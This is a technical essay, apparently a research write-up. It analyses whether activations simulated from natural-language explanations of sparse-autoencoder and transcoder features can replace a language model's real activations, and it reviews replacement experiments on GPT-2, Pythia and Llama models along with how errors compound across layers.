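$$\|e\|^2 = \sum_{\text{missed}} z_i^2 + \sum_{\text{false positives}} \hat{z}_i^2 + \sum_{\text{found}} (z_i - \hat{z}_i)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} \varepsilon_i \varepsilon_j\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

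The first three sums can only add to the error. The cross terms in the last sum add to it when similar features have errors of the same sign, and reduce it when a false positive on one feature coincides with a miss on a similar one.

The cross terms average out if the errors are independent and zero on average, or if the dot product of two features' directions is as likely to be negative as positive. Independence alone isn't enough. The errors on false positives are all negative, so the product of any two is positive even if the simulator makes them independently.

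Random directions meet the second condition. In $D$ dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{D}$, or 0.036 for GPT-2 small and 0.017 for Gemma 2 9B. If the errors are equally large, the cross terms typically change the squared length of their sum by a fraction $\sqrt{2/D}$, which is 5% for GPT-2 small and 2% for Gemma, however many errors there are.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is an artificial test set with 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions. The absolute cosine between a feature and its closest neighbour averages only about 0.15. But the features activate in correlated and hierarchical groups, as real concepts do (a golden retriever is a dog, and a dog is an animal). Related features make related mistakes more likely, and their directions in a trained dictionary may also be partly aligned.

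Small overlaps between errors matter even for a few dozen missed features, and much more for thousands of false positives. If $n$ errors of equal size have an average pairwise cosine of $\bar{c}$, the squared length of their sum is $1 + (n-1)\,\bar{c}$ times the sum of their individual squared lengths. On Gemma, 90% specificity produces roughly 13,100 false positives per token, so an average cosine of 0.001 would multiply the squared error by 14. At 99.9% specificity there are 131 false positives, and the same cosine would add only 13%.

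Families of similar features are a more likely source of trouble. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, imagines separate features for Central Park, New York City, New York State and the United States. If the explanations of several such features all came out as "places in New York", a simulator would mark them all as active on a sentence about Brooklyn. If 131 false positives came in families of ten, with a cosine of 0.5 between any two features in a family, they would add as much squared error as 720 unrelated ones.

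### Combining recall, precision and magnitude

If the cross terms are negligible, one formula gives the explained share for a simulator that only says whether a feature is on or off. Take a feature that is active on a share $p$ of tokens, with mean $\mu$ and coefficient of variation $c$ when active. The simulator has recall $r$ and precision $P$, and outputs $s = 1$ on the tokens it marks, which are a share $pr/P$ of all tokens. Then

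$$E[sa] = p\,r\,\mu, \qquad E[s^2] = \frac{p\,r}{P}, \qquad E[a^2] = p\,\mu^2(1+c^2)$$

The least-squares scale is then $P\mu$, the feature's mean multiplied by the precision. It reduces the squared error by $E[sa]^2/E[s^2]$, which as a share of $E[a^2]$ is

$$\text{explained share} = \frac{P \times r}{1 + c^2}$$

The table applies this formula to a dictionary like Gemma's, with 131,072 features, 50 of them active at a time, and $c = 0.5$. The shares are calculated, and only the recall of 42% and the specificity of 90% come from EleutherAI's measurements. The last column shows the error when every marked feature gets its full mean. A simulator that marked nothing would have an error of 1.

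| Recall | Specificity | Precision | Explained share with the best scale | Squared error with full-sized values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 90% | 0.16% | 0.05% | 210 |
| 42% | 99.9% | 14% | 5% | 2.8 |
| 42% | 99.99% | 62% | 21% | 0.87 |
| 95% | 99.998% | 95% | 72% | 0.28 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

As precision falls, the best scale shrinks towards zero. At 90% specificity, each marked feature gets 0.16% of its mean, and the decoder outputs little more than its constant vector. A poor simulator with well-calibrated values therefore has nearly the same effect as setting every feature to zero. If simulated activations do much more damage than marking no features, their values are probably too large for the simulator's precision, and a smaller scale would remove most of the excess damage even if the explanations didn't improve.

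The bottom row shows the most that on/off predictions can explain. Even with perfect detection, they can't explain 90% of the squared activation unless $c$ is at most 0.33. To reach 90% at $c = 0.5$, a simulator with perfect detection would also need a correlation of 0.71 between predicted and true strengths, and EleutherAI's best correlation was 0.21.

The formula assumes that the simulator is equally likely to find strong and weak activations. If it finds strong ones more often, the explained share is higher. For example, if the activations it finds are 20% stronger than average, the explained share is 1.44 times as high, so the 21% in the table becomes 30%.

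The table also assumes that all features are equally easy to simulate. If they differ and each has its own scale, the layer's explained share is the average of the features' own shares, weighted by squared activation. If half of the features, carrying half of the squared activation, had perfect explanations and the rest had the recall and specificity in the first row, the simulator would explain 40% with separate scales, because these would shrink the bad features' simulated activations to almost nothing. With one common scale, it would explain about 0.3%. A few thousand excellent explanations could therefore help more than a uniform improvement across the dictionary, but only if the experimenter knows which explanations are reliable.

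### From vector error to loss

The squared length of the error treats all directions alike, but the later layers don't. Let $\delta$ be the change that a splice makes to the activation, $p$ the original next-token probabilities, and $J$ the matrix that gives the effect of a small change in the activation on each logit (the raw score behind each probability). For small changes,

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top G\,\delta, \qquad G = J^\top\big(\text{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big)J$$

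The KL divergence has no first-order term because it is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, as *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) explains. Doubling a small error therefore quadruples the KL divergence.

The expression $\delta^\top G\,\delta$ is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the model's own probabilities. It is zero for an error that raises every logit equally, because such an error leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose the model gives "butter" a probability of 0.4, and an error raises its logit by 0.5 and leaves the others alone. The variance is $0.4 \times 0.6 \times 0.5^2 = 0.06$. The formula halves this to give 0.030 nats, close to the exact value of 0.031.

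The formula can be very inaccurate for large errors. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) notes that this approximation can be larger or smaller than the true KL divergence. If an error raises the logit of a token with a probability of 0.001 by 8, the approximation gives 0.03 nats, but the exact value is 1.37. False positives can cause this kind of error when they raise the logit of a word that doesn't fit the text.

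In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) measured how unevenly the sensitivity in $G$ is spread in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They added random directions to the residual stream at 14 strengths and found that the predicted KL divergence closely tracked the observed one. The sensitivity was concentrated in effectively 25 of 3,584 directions in Gemma 2 9B and 47 of 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. If those directions were all equally sensitive and the rest had no effect, an error lying entirely within them would cause about 145 times as much KL divergence as a random error of the same length in Gemma, and 87 times as much in Llama. The sensitive directions also change with the context, so the same error may be harmless in one sentence and harmful in another.

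Simulation errors probably fall on sensitive directions more often than random errors do, because they are made of feature directions. Shafran and Geva tested directions for 50 concepts, computing each one by subtracting the average activation on neutral text from the average on text about the concept. These directions had a 90% larger effect on the logits than random directions did, measured as a standard deviation. The KL divergence depends on the square of this effect, so it would be roughly 3.6 times as large.

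The cross terms also return in a new form, because two features with orthogonal directions in the activation can still push the same output. Orthogonality guarantees that the squared lengths of their errors add up, but it doesn't guarantee the same for the damage. If two errors each raise the logit of "butter" by 0.5, together they do about 0.12 nats of damage, twice the sum of what they would do separately.

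In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested how well the effects of features on a model's behaviour add up. They removed random subsets of a token's 16 strongest features and measured the effect on behaviours such as subject-verb agreement. The sum of the individual effects accounted for most of the variation in many of the 57 settings, though never all of it. For agreement in Mistral 7B, the sum left about 2% of the variation unexplained, compared with 12% when they divided the same part of the activation along random directions instead of feature directions. Halving the size of the removals made the effects more additive in eight of nine settings. These results are encouraging for a simulator that misses a few features, but the experiment never turned on features that should have been inactive, and it removed at most 16 features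 per token, far fewer than the thousands a simulator could get wrong.

### Dictionary errors against random errors

The best-studied nonrandom error is a dictionary's reconstruction error. Gurnee replaced GPT-2 small's residual stream with the reconstructions of autoencoders that had 32 features for each dimension of the activation and, for comparison, with random points as far from the true activation as the reconstructions were. Over 2 million tokens, the reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random points, depending on the layer. For autoencoders on the attention heads' outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

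Gurnee ruled out some simple explanations for the gap. Autoencoders of this type tend to produce vectors that are too short, but rescaling the original activation to the reconstruction's length caused almost no KL divergence. The gap also remained when he replaced the activation at only one token, so errors building up across the text couldn't account for it. The reconstruction was far more harmful than a typical random point on some tokens, but only about as harmful on others.

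One of his own hypotheses was that random points make a poor comparison. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and much of a random error lies in directions that the model may ignore. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested this with more realistic errors, taken from the difference between two other real activations or between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real ones. Uniformly random errors again did much less damage than the reconstructions, but the realistic errors generally did about as much. At layer 6 the damage was nearly equal, although the gap varied considerably between layers.

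So the errors of these dictionaries no longer look unusually harmful compared with other errors that resemble real activations. But they still do two to four times as much damage in GPT-2's residual stream as an error budget based on uniformly random noise would predict.

Lee and Heimersheim also tested single feature directions, which are closer to a simulator's mistakes. They added features that were inactive in the text, as a false positive does. These features changed the output more than uniformly random directions of the same length, and features from sparser dictionaries had larger effects. With a sparser dictionary, a simulator has fewer active features to predict, but each mistake of a given size may change the output more.

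Missed features may be even more harmful. Errors that subtracted the original activation changed the output more than errors that didn't, which Lee and Heimersheim connect with an earlier observation that removing a feature has a much greater effect than doubling it. A missed feature subtracts part of the original activation. The squared length weights both kinds of error equally, so it may underestimate the importance of recall.

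The KL divergence stayed low while the error was short, then rose more steeply as the error grew longer. End-to-end autoencoders, which are trained to preserve the model's output, make large reconstruction errors that cause little KL divergence, but the divergence rises sharply when experimenters stretch those errors beyond a length of about 50. Two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. Simulating features from such an autoencoder might leave less room for additional errors than its low starting loss suggests.

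*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that activations assembled from dictionary features lack the flat region around real activations, where small changes have little effect on the model's output. This was true even when the combinations imitated the statistics and geometry of real activations. The model may therefore be more sensitive to further errors in a vector built from partly wrong features than to errors in a real activation.

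A commenter on Gurnee's post proposed a closer test of simulation: change the feature activations slightly, keep the number of active features the same, and compare the resulting error with a random error of equal length. The commenter expected the feature errors to do more damage, because later layers may filter out small disturbances spread over many directions but respond to changes concentrated in a few features.

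The dictionary's error may also combine with the simulator's. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the dictionary's error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its length. Larger dictionaries mostly had high error in the same contexts as smaller ones. If those contexts are also hard to explain in words, both kinds of error will be largest on the same tokens, and the damage there could exceed the sum of what each would cause alone.

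If GPT-2's perplexity may rise by 20%, simulation can add only 0.10 nats to the loss beyond the 0.081 nats added by Delisle and Tan's dictionary. That dictionary left 14.9% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. If loss grows in proportion to squared error, and squared activations again serve as a proxy for variance, a simulator with an explained share of 72% would add roughly 0.13 nats, which exceeds the limit. Perfect detection with constant values would add 0.09 nats, just within it. Both estimates are probably too low, because small errors like the dictionary's fall partly in the flat region around the real activation, so scaling up from them understates the effect of larger errors.

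## What happened when one layer's features were simulated

Given the recall and specificity simulators have reached so far, simulated activations should help little and could do more damage than having no features at all. Researchers have also tested this directly by replacing real activations with simulated ones, first for single neurons and later for every feature of one layer.

### One neuron at a time

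Bills and colleagues included a replacement test in their 2023 work on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 predicted a neuron's activations from its explanation, and the researchers ran GPT-2 XL with these predictions in place of the neuron's real values. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give the resulting ablation score as

$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{E\big[\text{JSD}(m_{\text{sim}},\, m)\big]}{E\big[\text{JSD}(m_{\text{mean}},\, m)\big]}$$

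Here $m$ is the intact model's next-token distribution, $m_{\text{sim}}$ is the distribution with the neuron simulated, and $m_{\text{mean}}$ is the distribution with the neuron held at its average value. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, and it is averaged over the tokens of a text. A perfect simulation scores 1, a simulation that changes the distribution as much as holding the neuron at its average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

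The test took a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly reported the correlation between simulated and true activations, which they found to be a reasonable proxy. For small changes, both divergences grow with the square of the error. So if the neuron matters equally on all tokens, the ablation score is roughly the share of the neuron's variance that the simulated values explain. With the best linear scaling, that share is the squared correlation.

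Most of the correlations were low, averaging 0.147 in layer 10 even on a mixture of random and strongly activating text. A neuron with that correlation would have an ablation score of about 0.02, so simulating it would be hardly better than holding it at its mean activation. Scores also dropped steeply for larger models, and Bills and colleagues suggest that later layers may be harder to explain.

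They had more success explaining directions they had optimized than explaining the model's own neurons. They started from a random direction in layer 10, had GPT-4 explain it and simulate its activations, adjusted the direction to correlate better with the simulated values, and repeated. The resulting directions had an average correlation of 0.718, higher than that of about 98.5% of neurons. A correlation of that size would correspond to an ablation score of about 0.5. But the procedure selects directions that are easy to explain, so the result doesn't show that such directions could make up a whole layer.

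Also in 2023, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested the GPT-2 XL explanations as causal claims in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. If an explanation names a concept, intervening on the neuron should change how the model handles that concept. They found little to no such effect, even for the explanations with the highest confidence. A neuron could fail this test and still be easy to simulate, for instance if many other neurons carry the same information. But simulating it well would then matter little to the model's predictions.

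Even a good ablation score is weak evidence that simulated activations can replace a whole layer's real ones, because all the other neurons keep their real values during the test. Suppose that holding one neuron at its mean causes a divergence of 0.00004 nats and simulating it causes 0.00003, for a score of 0.25. Each feedforward block in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons. If the divergences added up, simulating them all would cause a divergence of 0.19 nats, which is large given that the maximum is 0.69.

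### Token patterns for a whole dictionary

Gao and colleagues simulated every feature in a dictionary at once, using token patterns instead of English explanations. Their method, an improved version of Neuron to Graph (N2G), builds the patterns by editing texts and checking whether the feature stays active. Suppose a feature is active on "moon" in "She was over the moon", and the shortest ending that still activates it is "over the moon". The method then replaces the remaining tokens one at a time with a padding token, which has no content. If the feature stays active when "the" is replaced, that position becomes a wildcard, so the pattern is "over", any token, "moon". The method also adds a padding token at the start of the text to check whether the feature depends on its position.

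The method finds a pattern for each of up to 16 randomly chosen activations of a feature, then merges the patterns into a tree, combining any branches they share. To simulate the feature on new text, it follows the tree as far as the text matches, and the point it reaches determines the simulated activation. A feature that is active on hundreds of unrelated phrases will have low recall because 16 examples can't cover them.

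Gao and colleagues simulated feature activations for dictionaries of GPT-2 small's residual stream at layer 8, three-quarters of the way through the network. They scaled the simulated values by least squares, decoded them and ran the rest of the network on the result. With the best dictionary, GPT-2 predicted text better than a bigram model, which sees only the current token. But the simulation left most of the dictionary's reconstruction unexplained, and the loss was well above that with the true feature activations.

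Beating a bigram model is harder than beating zero ablation. A bigram model predicts from the current token, while after zero ablation the later layers can at best predict from overall token frequencies. But patterns that only identified the token at each position might have been enough to beat the bigram model, because the remaining quarter of GPT-2 still has working attention heads, which can combine information from several tokens.

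The simulated features worked better in dictionaries with more features and fewer active at a time. Having fewer active features makes a dictionary's own reconstruction worse, so this is direct evidence that the best dictionary for simulation isn't the one whose reconstruction adds the least loss. But token patterns favour sparse features, which often depend on a few specific words, so an English-language simulator might work best with a different dictionary.

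### English explanations for a layer of Pythia 160M

In January 2025, Paulo and Belrose published the fullest attempt to replace real activations with ones simulated from English explanations. They simulated all 32,768 features of their transcoder for Pythia 160M's sixth feedforward block and, separately, those of their autoencoder on the residual stream at the same layer. Their simulator, Llama 3 8B Instruct, has about 50 times as many parameters as Pythia 160M.

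The test passages came from the Pile, the text collection Pythia was trained on. In each passage, Paulo and Belrose simulated the features on the last token only, inserted the result into the model and measured the loss on the next token. The transcoder's 10,000 passages required about 327 million predictions.

The test replaced activations at only one position, so the later layers could still use the real activations from all the earlier tokens. This made it easier than a true rewrite, in which every position would contain simulated activations. Rewriting a 64-token passage would take about 2.1 million predictions for a single layer.

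The untouched model had a loss of 3.19 nats on these passages, a perplexity of about 24. Paulo and Belrose compared the damage from each replacement with the loss of checkpoints from earlier in training:

| Transcoder test at layer 6 | Share of training data for a checkpoint with similar loss |
|---|---|
| True feature activations | 25% |
| All features simulated, with quantile normalisation | 10–15% |
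| Block output set to zero | About the same as with simulated features |
| All features simulated, without quantile normalisation | Barely trained at all |

Simulating the features removed all or nearly all of the benefit that the true ones provide over a zero vector. Paulo and Belrose report similar results for the residual stream, where using the dictionary with true activations had already reduced the model's performance to the level it reached after about 10% of its training data.

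### Replacing only some of the features

The researchers also mixed real and simulated activations, gradually increasing the share of simulated features. In one version they started with the features whose explanations had the highest detection scores, and in another they chose features at random. For comparison, they set part of the transcoder to zero.

Loss rose as the share of simulated features grew. Simulating the best-explained features first raised loss only slightly less than zeroing did, whatever the share. Simulating randomly chosen features raised it more than zeroing did. The two ways of choosing features must give the same loss once all features are simulated, because they then replace the same ones.

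Choosing features by detection score helped, as expected, since explanations with higher scores also had higher recall and specificity. But it may have helped partly because those features matter less. If common, influential features tend to be harder to explain, simulating the best-explained ones inaccurately would do less damage. Zeroing exactly the features that the simulator replaces would test this. The paper doesn't specify which features were zeroed, so the comparison with zeroing can't separate the effect of good simulation from that of low importance.

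Without quantile normalisation, simulating even 20% of the features failed to preserve the model's performance. Twenty percent is about 6,550 features, of which an average of 6.4 are truly active at a token. At the 80% specificity that Paulo and Belrose measured, the simulator would wrongly mark about 1,310 more as active. If TopK then chose from real and simulated values together, these false positives could push out features that still had their true activations.

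Normalisation removed most of these false positives but left the rest at full strength, whereas Gao and colleagues' least-squares scale shrinks the simulated activations when precision is low. Their token patterns also produce far fewer false positives than an overconfident language model does. These differences could explain why the simpler explanations gave the more encouraging result, although the two tests used different models, baselines and measures of damage.

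### Were the simulated features better than nothing?

The paper's abstract describes the loss increase from simulated features as "statistically similar" to that from a zero vector, while its introduction describes it as only slightly smaller. The paper concludes that simulation could not outperform zeroing. These descriptions are compatible if the simulated features did slightly better, but within the margin of error. The introduction's wording alone could suggest a small real benefit, which the results don't establish.

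The measure of damage, the median absolute change in loss, adds to the doubt because a few very bad predictions barely affect it. False positives can cause such predictions by introducing concepts unrelated to the text, whereas a zero vector introduces none. Simulated features that match zeroing on the median could well do worse on the mean.

It is also unclear what the zero baseline was. With every feature inactive, the transcoder still outputs $W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$, the linear shortcut from the block's real input plus a constant. This should approximate the block much better than a vector of zeros. However, Paulo and Belrose describe the baseline both as a zero vector in place of the block's output and as a predictor that marks every feature inactive. The two are equivalent only if the shortcut and the constant are removed, and the paper doesn't specify whether they were kept in either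 condition. The result could therefore mean different things:

| Shortcut and constant with simulated features | Shortcut and constant in the baseline | What equal loss would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | The simulated features added nothing to the linear approximation |
| Kept | Removed | The simulated features cancelled the whole benefit of the linear approximation |
| Removed | Removed | The simulated features were worth no more than an empty output |

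If the shortcut was present only in the simulated runs, the explanations performed worse than the main result suggests, because switching off all the features would have improved the model. The autoencoder had no shortcut and gave similar results, so the shortcut can't be the only reason for the failure. But even an autoencoder outputs a constant vector when all its features are inactive.

The same uncertainty makes it hard to infer how many features the simulator got right. If all features are equally strong, a capped simulator performs as well as an empty output when half of its choices are correct. But if the simulated runs kept the shortcut and the zeroed runs did not, the simulator could have performed as well as zeroing with far fewer than half of its choices correct.

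### The better result in the appendix

Simulation did beat zeroing when Paulo and Belrose normalised the ratings to match each feature's true activations on the test passages. The simulator's ratings still determined which passages got which values, but the exact set of values came from the true activations.

Matching the test passages helps most with rare features. A feature active on one token in 10,000 has a 37% chance of never being active in 10,000 test passages. If it never is, matching sets all its ratings to zero and so causes no false positives, whereas the ordinary method would wrongly mark it as active about once on average. A feature active on one token in 100,000 has a 90% chance of being absent. The explanations don't indicate which features will be absent.

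Paulo and Belrose expect that ordinary normalisation would also beat zeroing with 100,000 passages, because its results would then be closer to those of normalisation with the true distribution. But the two results could converge at a loss no better than zeroing. More calibration data would improve ordinary normalisation, while a larger test set would leave fewer features absent and so reduce the advantage of knowing the true distribution.

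The same ratings may have been used for calibration and testing, which could also have helped the simulator. The total of 327 million predictions covers only one set of 10,000 passages. If the ratings were reused, the cut-offs fitted the test ratings exactly, though this alone wouldn't show where a feature was truly active.

### What one small model can show

This combination of dictionary, explanations and simulator failed in the Pythia experiment, but that doesn't show that English explanations can't work in general. The simulator was small even for January 2025. Its prompt allowed for a quality score with each explanation, the most helpful addition in EleutherAI's Gemma test, so the lack of a score probably doesn't explain the failure. A stronger simulator might make fewer false positives, and explanations that state their exceptions would give it more information.

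The gap in loss between a zeroed block and a perfect simulation is also narrow in a small model, so moderately better explanations might produce a gain too small to detect. A stricter test would simulate several positions per passage, report the mean loss and include a run with all features inactive but everything else in place. If more specific explanations don't lower the loss below that run's, they still account for none of the loss that the true features recover.

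### Programs in place of attention heads

A more recent experiment got better results by replacing a different part of the model, the attention weights, which set how much information an attention head takes from each earlier token. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, write Python programs that predict these weights from the text. They ran the replacement test on GPT-2 small, TinyLlama 1.1B and Llama 3.2 3B.

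Before the final projection, a head's output is $A\,V$, where $A$ contains the attention weights and each row of $V$ contains the information available from one token. The program replaces $A$ with a prediction $\hat{A}$, but the model still computes $V$. The program therefore explains where a head takes information from but not what that information is, so this replacement is more limited than simulating a layer's features.

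Claude received examples of each head's strongest attention weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. After writing a program, it saw where the program had done best and worst and had one chance to revise it. Hayes and colleagues measured the match between real and predicted weights as

$$\text{IoU}(A, \hat{A}) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

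If a head divides its attention among three tokens as (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the program predicts (1, 0, 0), the score for that row is 0.7/1.3, or 54%. The best programs averaged 79% for Llama 3.2 3B. The paper gives two different averages for each of the other two models, 69% and 61% for GPT-2 and 74% and 67% for TinyLlama.

For 96% of heads in GPT-2 and nearly all in TinyLlama, the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head. In TinyLlama, choosing from the whole library of programs raised the average score from 28% to 67%. Feature explanations could benefit from the same approach, since an existing explanation can be tested on another feature's examples without writing a new one. But with rare features, a large library would also make a false match more likely.

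Hayes and colleagues replaced the best-matched heads first, wherever they were in the network. With 25% of the heads replaced, perplexity on TinyStories rose by as little as 16% on average (0.15 nats), which is within a 20% limit on the increase but not a 10% one. The increase would probably be larger on other text, because TinyStories is much simpler than ordinary text and is the collection Claude saw when writing the programs.

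The result is less impressive when the programs are compared with deleting the same heads. In GPT-2 and Llama, using programs raised perplexity less than deletion did at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two methods did equally well until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. Hayes and colleagues think that most of the best-matched heads are attention sinks, which direct nearly all of their attention to the first token and contribute little. Such heads are easy to describe in a program, but deleting them also does little harm.

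They also tested the models on six question-answering benchmarks and found that replacing 30–40% of heads caused no significant loss of performance. They take this as evidence that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do. But GPT-2 did about as well when they deleted up to roughly half of its heads instead, and TinyLlama did about as well when they deleted up to about a third. The benchmarks therefore can't show that the programs capture much in these two models. Each accuracy is also based on only 200 questions, so its margin of error is up to about 7 percentage points.

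Replacing a head with the wrong program was far more harmful than deleting it. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% when Hayes and colleagues replaced only 5–10% of the heads, each with a program from a different category. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a wrong program always passes on a full-strength mixture of information from the wrong tokens.

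## What changes when many layers are replaced

A complete rewrite would replace every layer at every token, so each layer's input would contain errors from the layers before it. The total damage depends on the size of the error each layer adds and on how later layers transform it.

### How errors travel

Let $x_\ell$ be the original model's residual stream at the input of layer $\ell$, for all tokens of a text together, and let $f_\ell$ be what the layer adds to it. The rewritten layer adds $g_\ell$ instead. If its input is already wrong by $\delta_\ell$, then for small errors

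$$\delta_{\ell+1} \approx J_\ell\,\delta_\ell + e_\ell, \qquad J_\ell = I + \frac{\partial g_\ell}{\partial x}, \qquad e_\ell = g_\ell(x_\ell) - f_\ell(x_\ell)$$

The new error $e_\ell$ is what the layer would get wrong even with the right input. The Jacobian $J_\ell$ is the matrix that turns a small change in the layer's input into the resulting change in its output. Applying the formula to one layer after another gives the error after $n$ layers:

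$$\delta_{n+1} \approx \sum_{\ell=1}^{n} J_n J_{n-1}\cdots J_{\ell+1}\,e_\ell$$

To first order, each replaced layer adds one term to the final error, transformed by the Jacobians of all the layers after it. These Jacobians include attention, so an error at one token also reaches later tokens. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 16 tokens with independent errors of equal length, their average is about a quarter as long as each error. If the simulator makes the same error on all 16 tokens, averaging doesn't reduce it.

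Small errors from different layers combine in the same way as feature errors within one layer. If each of $n$ layers would cause a KL divergence of $c$ on its own, and the effects of any two layers' errors on the output have a correlation of $\rho$, together they cause

$$\text{KL} \approx n\,c\,\big[1 + (n-1)\,\rho\big]$$

The errors from $n$ replaced layers have a total effect of $nc$ if they are independent and $n^2c$ if they are fully aligned, where $c$ is the effect of one layer's error alone. Even a correlation of 0.1 between layers' errors would roughly double the independent total for 12 layers and multiply it by 6.9 for 60.

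If each layer also amplifies or shrinks the errors it receives, early errors contribute more or less to the total error than late ones. The table shows the total as a multiple of the error the last layer would cause alone.

| Change in the error's length per layer | 12 layers, independent | 12 layers, aligned | 60 layers, independent | 60 layers, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks by 5% | 7 | 85 | 10 | 364 |
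| Stays the same | 12 | 144 | 60 | 3,600 |
| Grows by 5% | 22 | 253 | 3,400 | 125,000 |

The largest of these values indicate only that the model would stop working, because the small-error formula becomes inaccurate long before that point. If each layer damps errors by 5%, replacing 60 layers does only about 40% more damage than replacing 12 when the errors are independent, but over four times as much when they are aligned. If each layer amplifies errors by 5%, a deep model fails even when the errors are independent.

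Real models can both damp and amplify errors from earlier layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues point out in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) that the norm of the residual stream often grows exponentially from layer to layer. Because each block normalises its input, an early error that stays the same size has less and less effect on later blocks. But the model has to amplify any information it needs later, and it would also amplify errors in the same directions. For models with pruned weights, *Determining Layer-wise Sparsity for Large Language Models Through a Theoretical Perspective* (2025) proves that a larger error in one layer raises the lower bound on the next layer's error. That makes complete damping unlikely but doesn't show how fast the actual error grows.

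### A budget of 0.1 nats

Suppose replacing every layer's activations is allowed to add at most 0.1 nats to the loss, which raises perplexity by about 10%. If the layers' losses add up, each layer can add at most 0.0083 nats in a 12-layer model and 0.0017 in a 60-layer one. If the errors are fully aligned, the limits per layer fall to 0.0007 and 0.00003 nats.

A single dictionary already raises the loss by far more than this. The smallest increase in Delisle and Tan's comparison was 0.080 nats, about 10 times the amount allowed for one of 12 layers and 48 times the amount allowed for one of 60. An older dictionary for layer 2 of Pythia 70M, from *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), raised perplexity from 25 to 40, an increase in loss of 0.47 nats. This is nearly five times the amount allowed for the whole model.

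If loss is proportional to squared error, the variance that Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 dictionary leaves unexplained outside the dominant direction would have to fall from 14.9% to about 1.5%, even before simulation added any error. A transcoder may be easier to keep within the limit because it replaces only one block's output.

Layers also differ in how many active features they need. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for all 36 feedforward blocks of Qwen3 8B. With 10 active features per layer, the unexplained variance was 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19 and under 4% in the last. When they let the dictionary distribute the same 360 active features freely across layers, it moved many from the last layers to the middle ones. The average unexplained variance fell only from 27.6% to 27.1%, so the better distribution did not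 make up for having too few active features in total.

### Simulating from text or from earlier features

How errors accumulate also depends on the simulator's input. Text-driven simulation predicts every layer's features from their explanations and the text, while feature-driven simulation predicts a later layer's features from the simulated features of earlier layers.

In Ameisen and colleagues' analysis of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model computes 36 + 59 using features for the two numbers, then a feature for a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9, then features for the sum. A text-driven explanation of the middle feature might be "additions of a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9". A simulator can apply this to the text correctly even if it simulated the features for 36 and 59 incorrectly. A feature-driven explanation would be "active when the features for a final 6 and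 a final 9 are both active", so a simulator that missed either of those features would miss this one too.

Text-driven simulation prevents a wrong activation in layer 3 from causing errors in the simulation of layer 7, but it doesn't show that layer 7's features are computed from layer 3's. If the simulator replaces the entire residual stream at every token in both layers, the second replacement overwrites the first, and the loss would be the same even if layer 3's explanations were nonsense. The explanations would describe what each layer represents but not how the model computes later layers from earlier ones, which a successful feature-driven simulation would account for.

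When a feedforward block is simulated from text, $g_\ell$ in the propagation formula no longer depends on the running stream. Earlier errors still spread along the stream and through attention, but the simulated block can neither amplify nor correct them. A transcoder with a linear shortcut is a partial exception, because the shortcut still takes the running stream as input and passes on its errors.

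Text-driven errors may be correlated, though. On a prompt that pairs cities with countries, Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The explanations of such features would be nearly identical, so a simulator that wrongly applied one would probably apply them all. Seven equally large false positives that push the output in the same direction do 49 times the damage of one, while seven independent ones do 7 times the damage.

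In a feature-driven simulation, long chains would mainly cause missed features. If the simulator has a 90% chance of finding each feature when it has found the one before, it completes a seven-step chain 48% of the time. At 42%, the recall EleutherAI measured on Gemma, it would complete the chain 0.2% of the time. Real features often have several inputs, so a single miss wouldn't always break the chain.

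All the experiments described so far simulated activations from the text alone. Bills and colleagues replaced single neurons, while Gao and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose, and EleutherAI each worked on one layer at a time. Hayes and colleagues' programs for attention heads in many layers also took only the text as input, although errors in earlier layers could still affect later ones through the heads' outputs. Nobody appears to have simulated one layer's features from another layer's simulated features.

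### Every feedforward block at once

Several groups have replaced all of a model's feedforward blocks with dictionaries, but they used the real encoders instead of simulators. Each encoder reads the residual stream, including errors from earlier layers. These results are a practical upper limit for feature-driven simulation, since a simulator would have to get the same information from words. A perfect text-driven simulator could avoid the encoders' mistakes because it would predict the original model's features, but the dictionaries' errors would remain.

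Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of every feedforward block from that layer on:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

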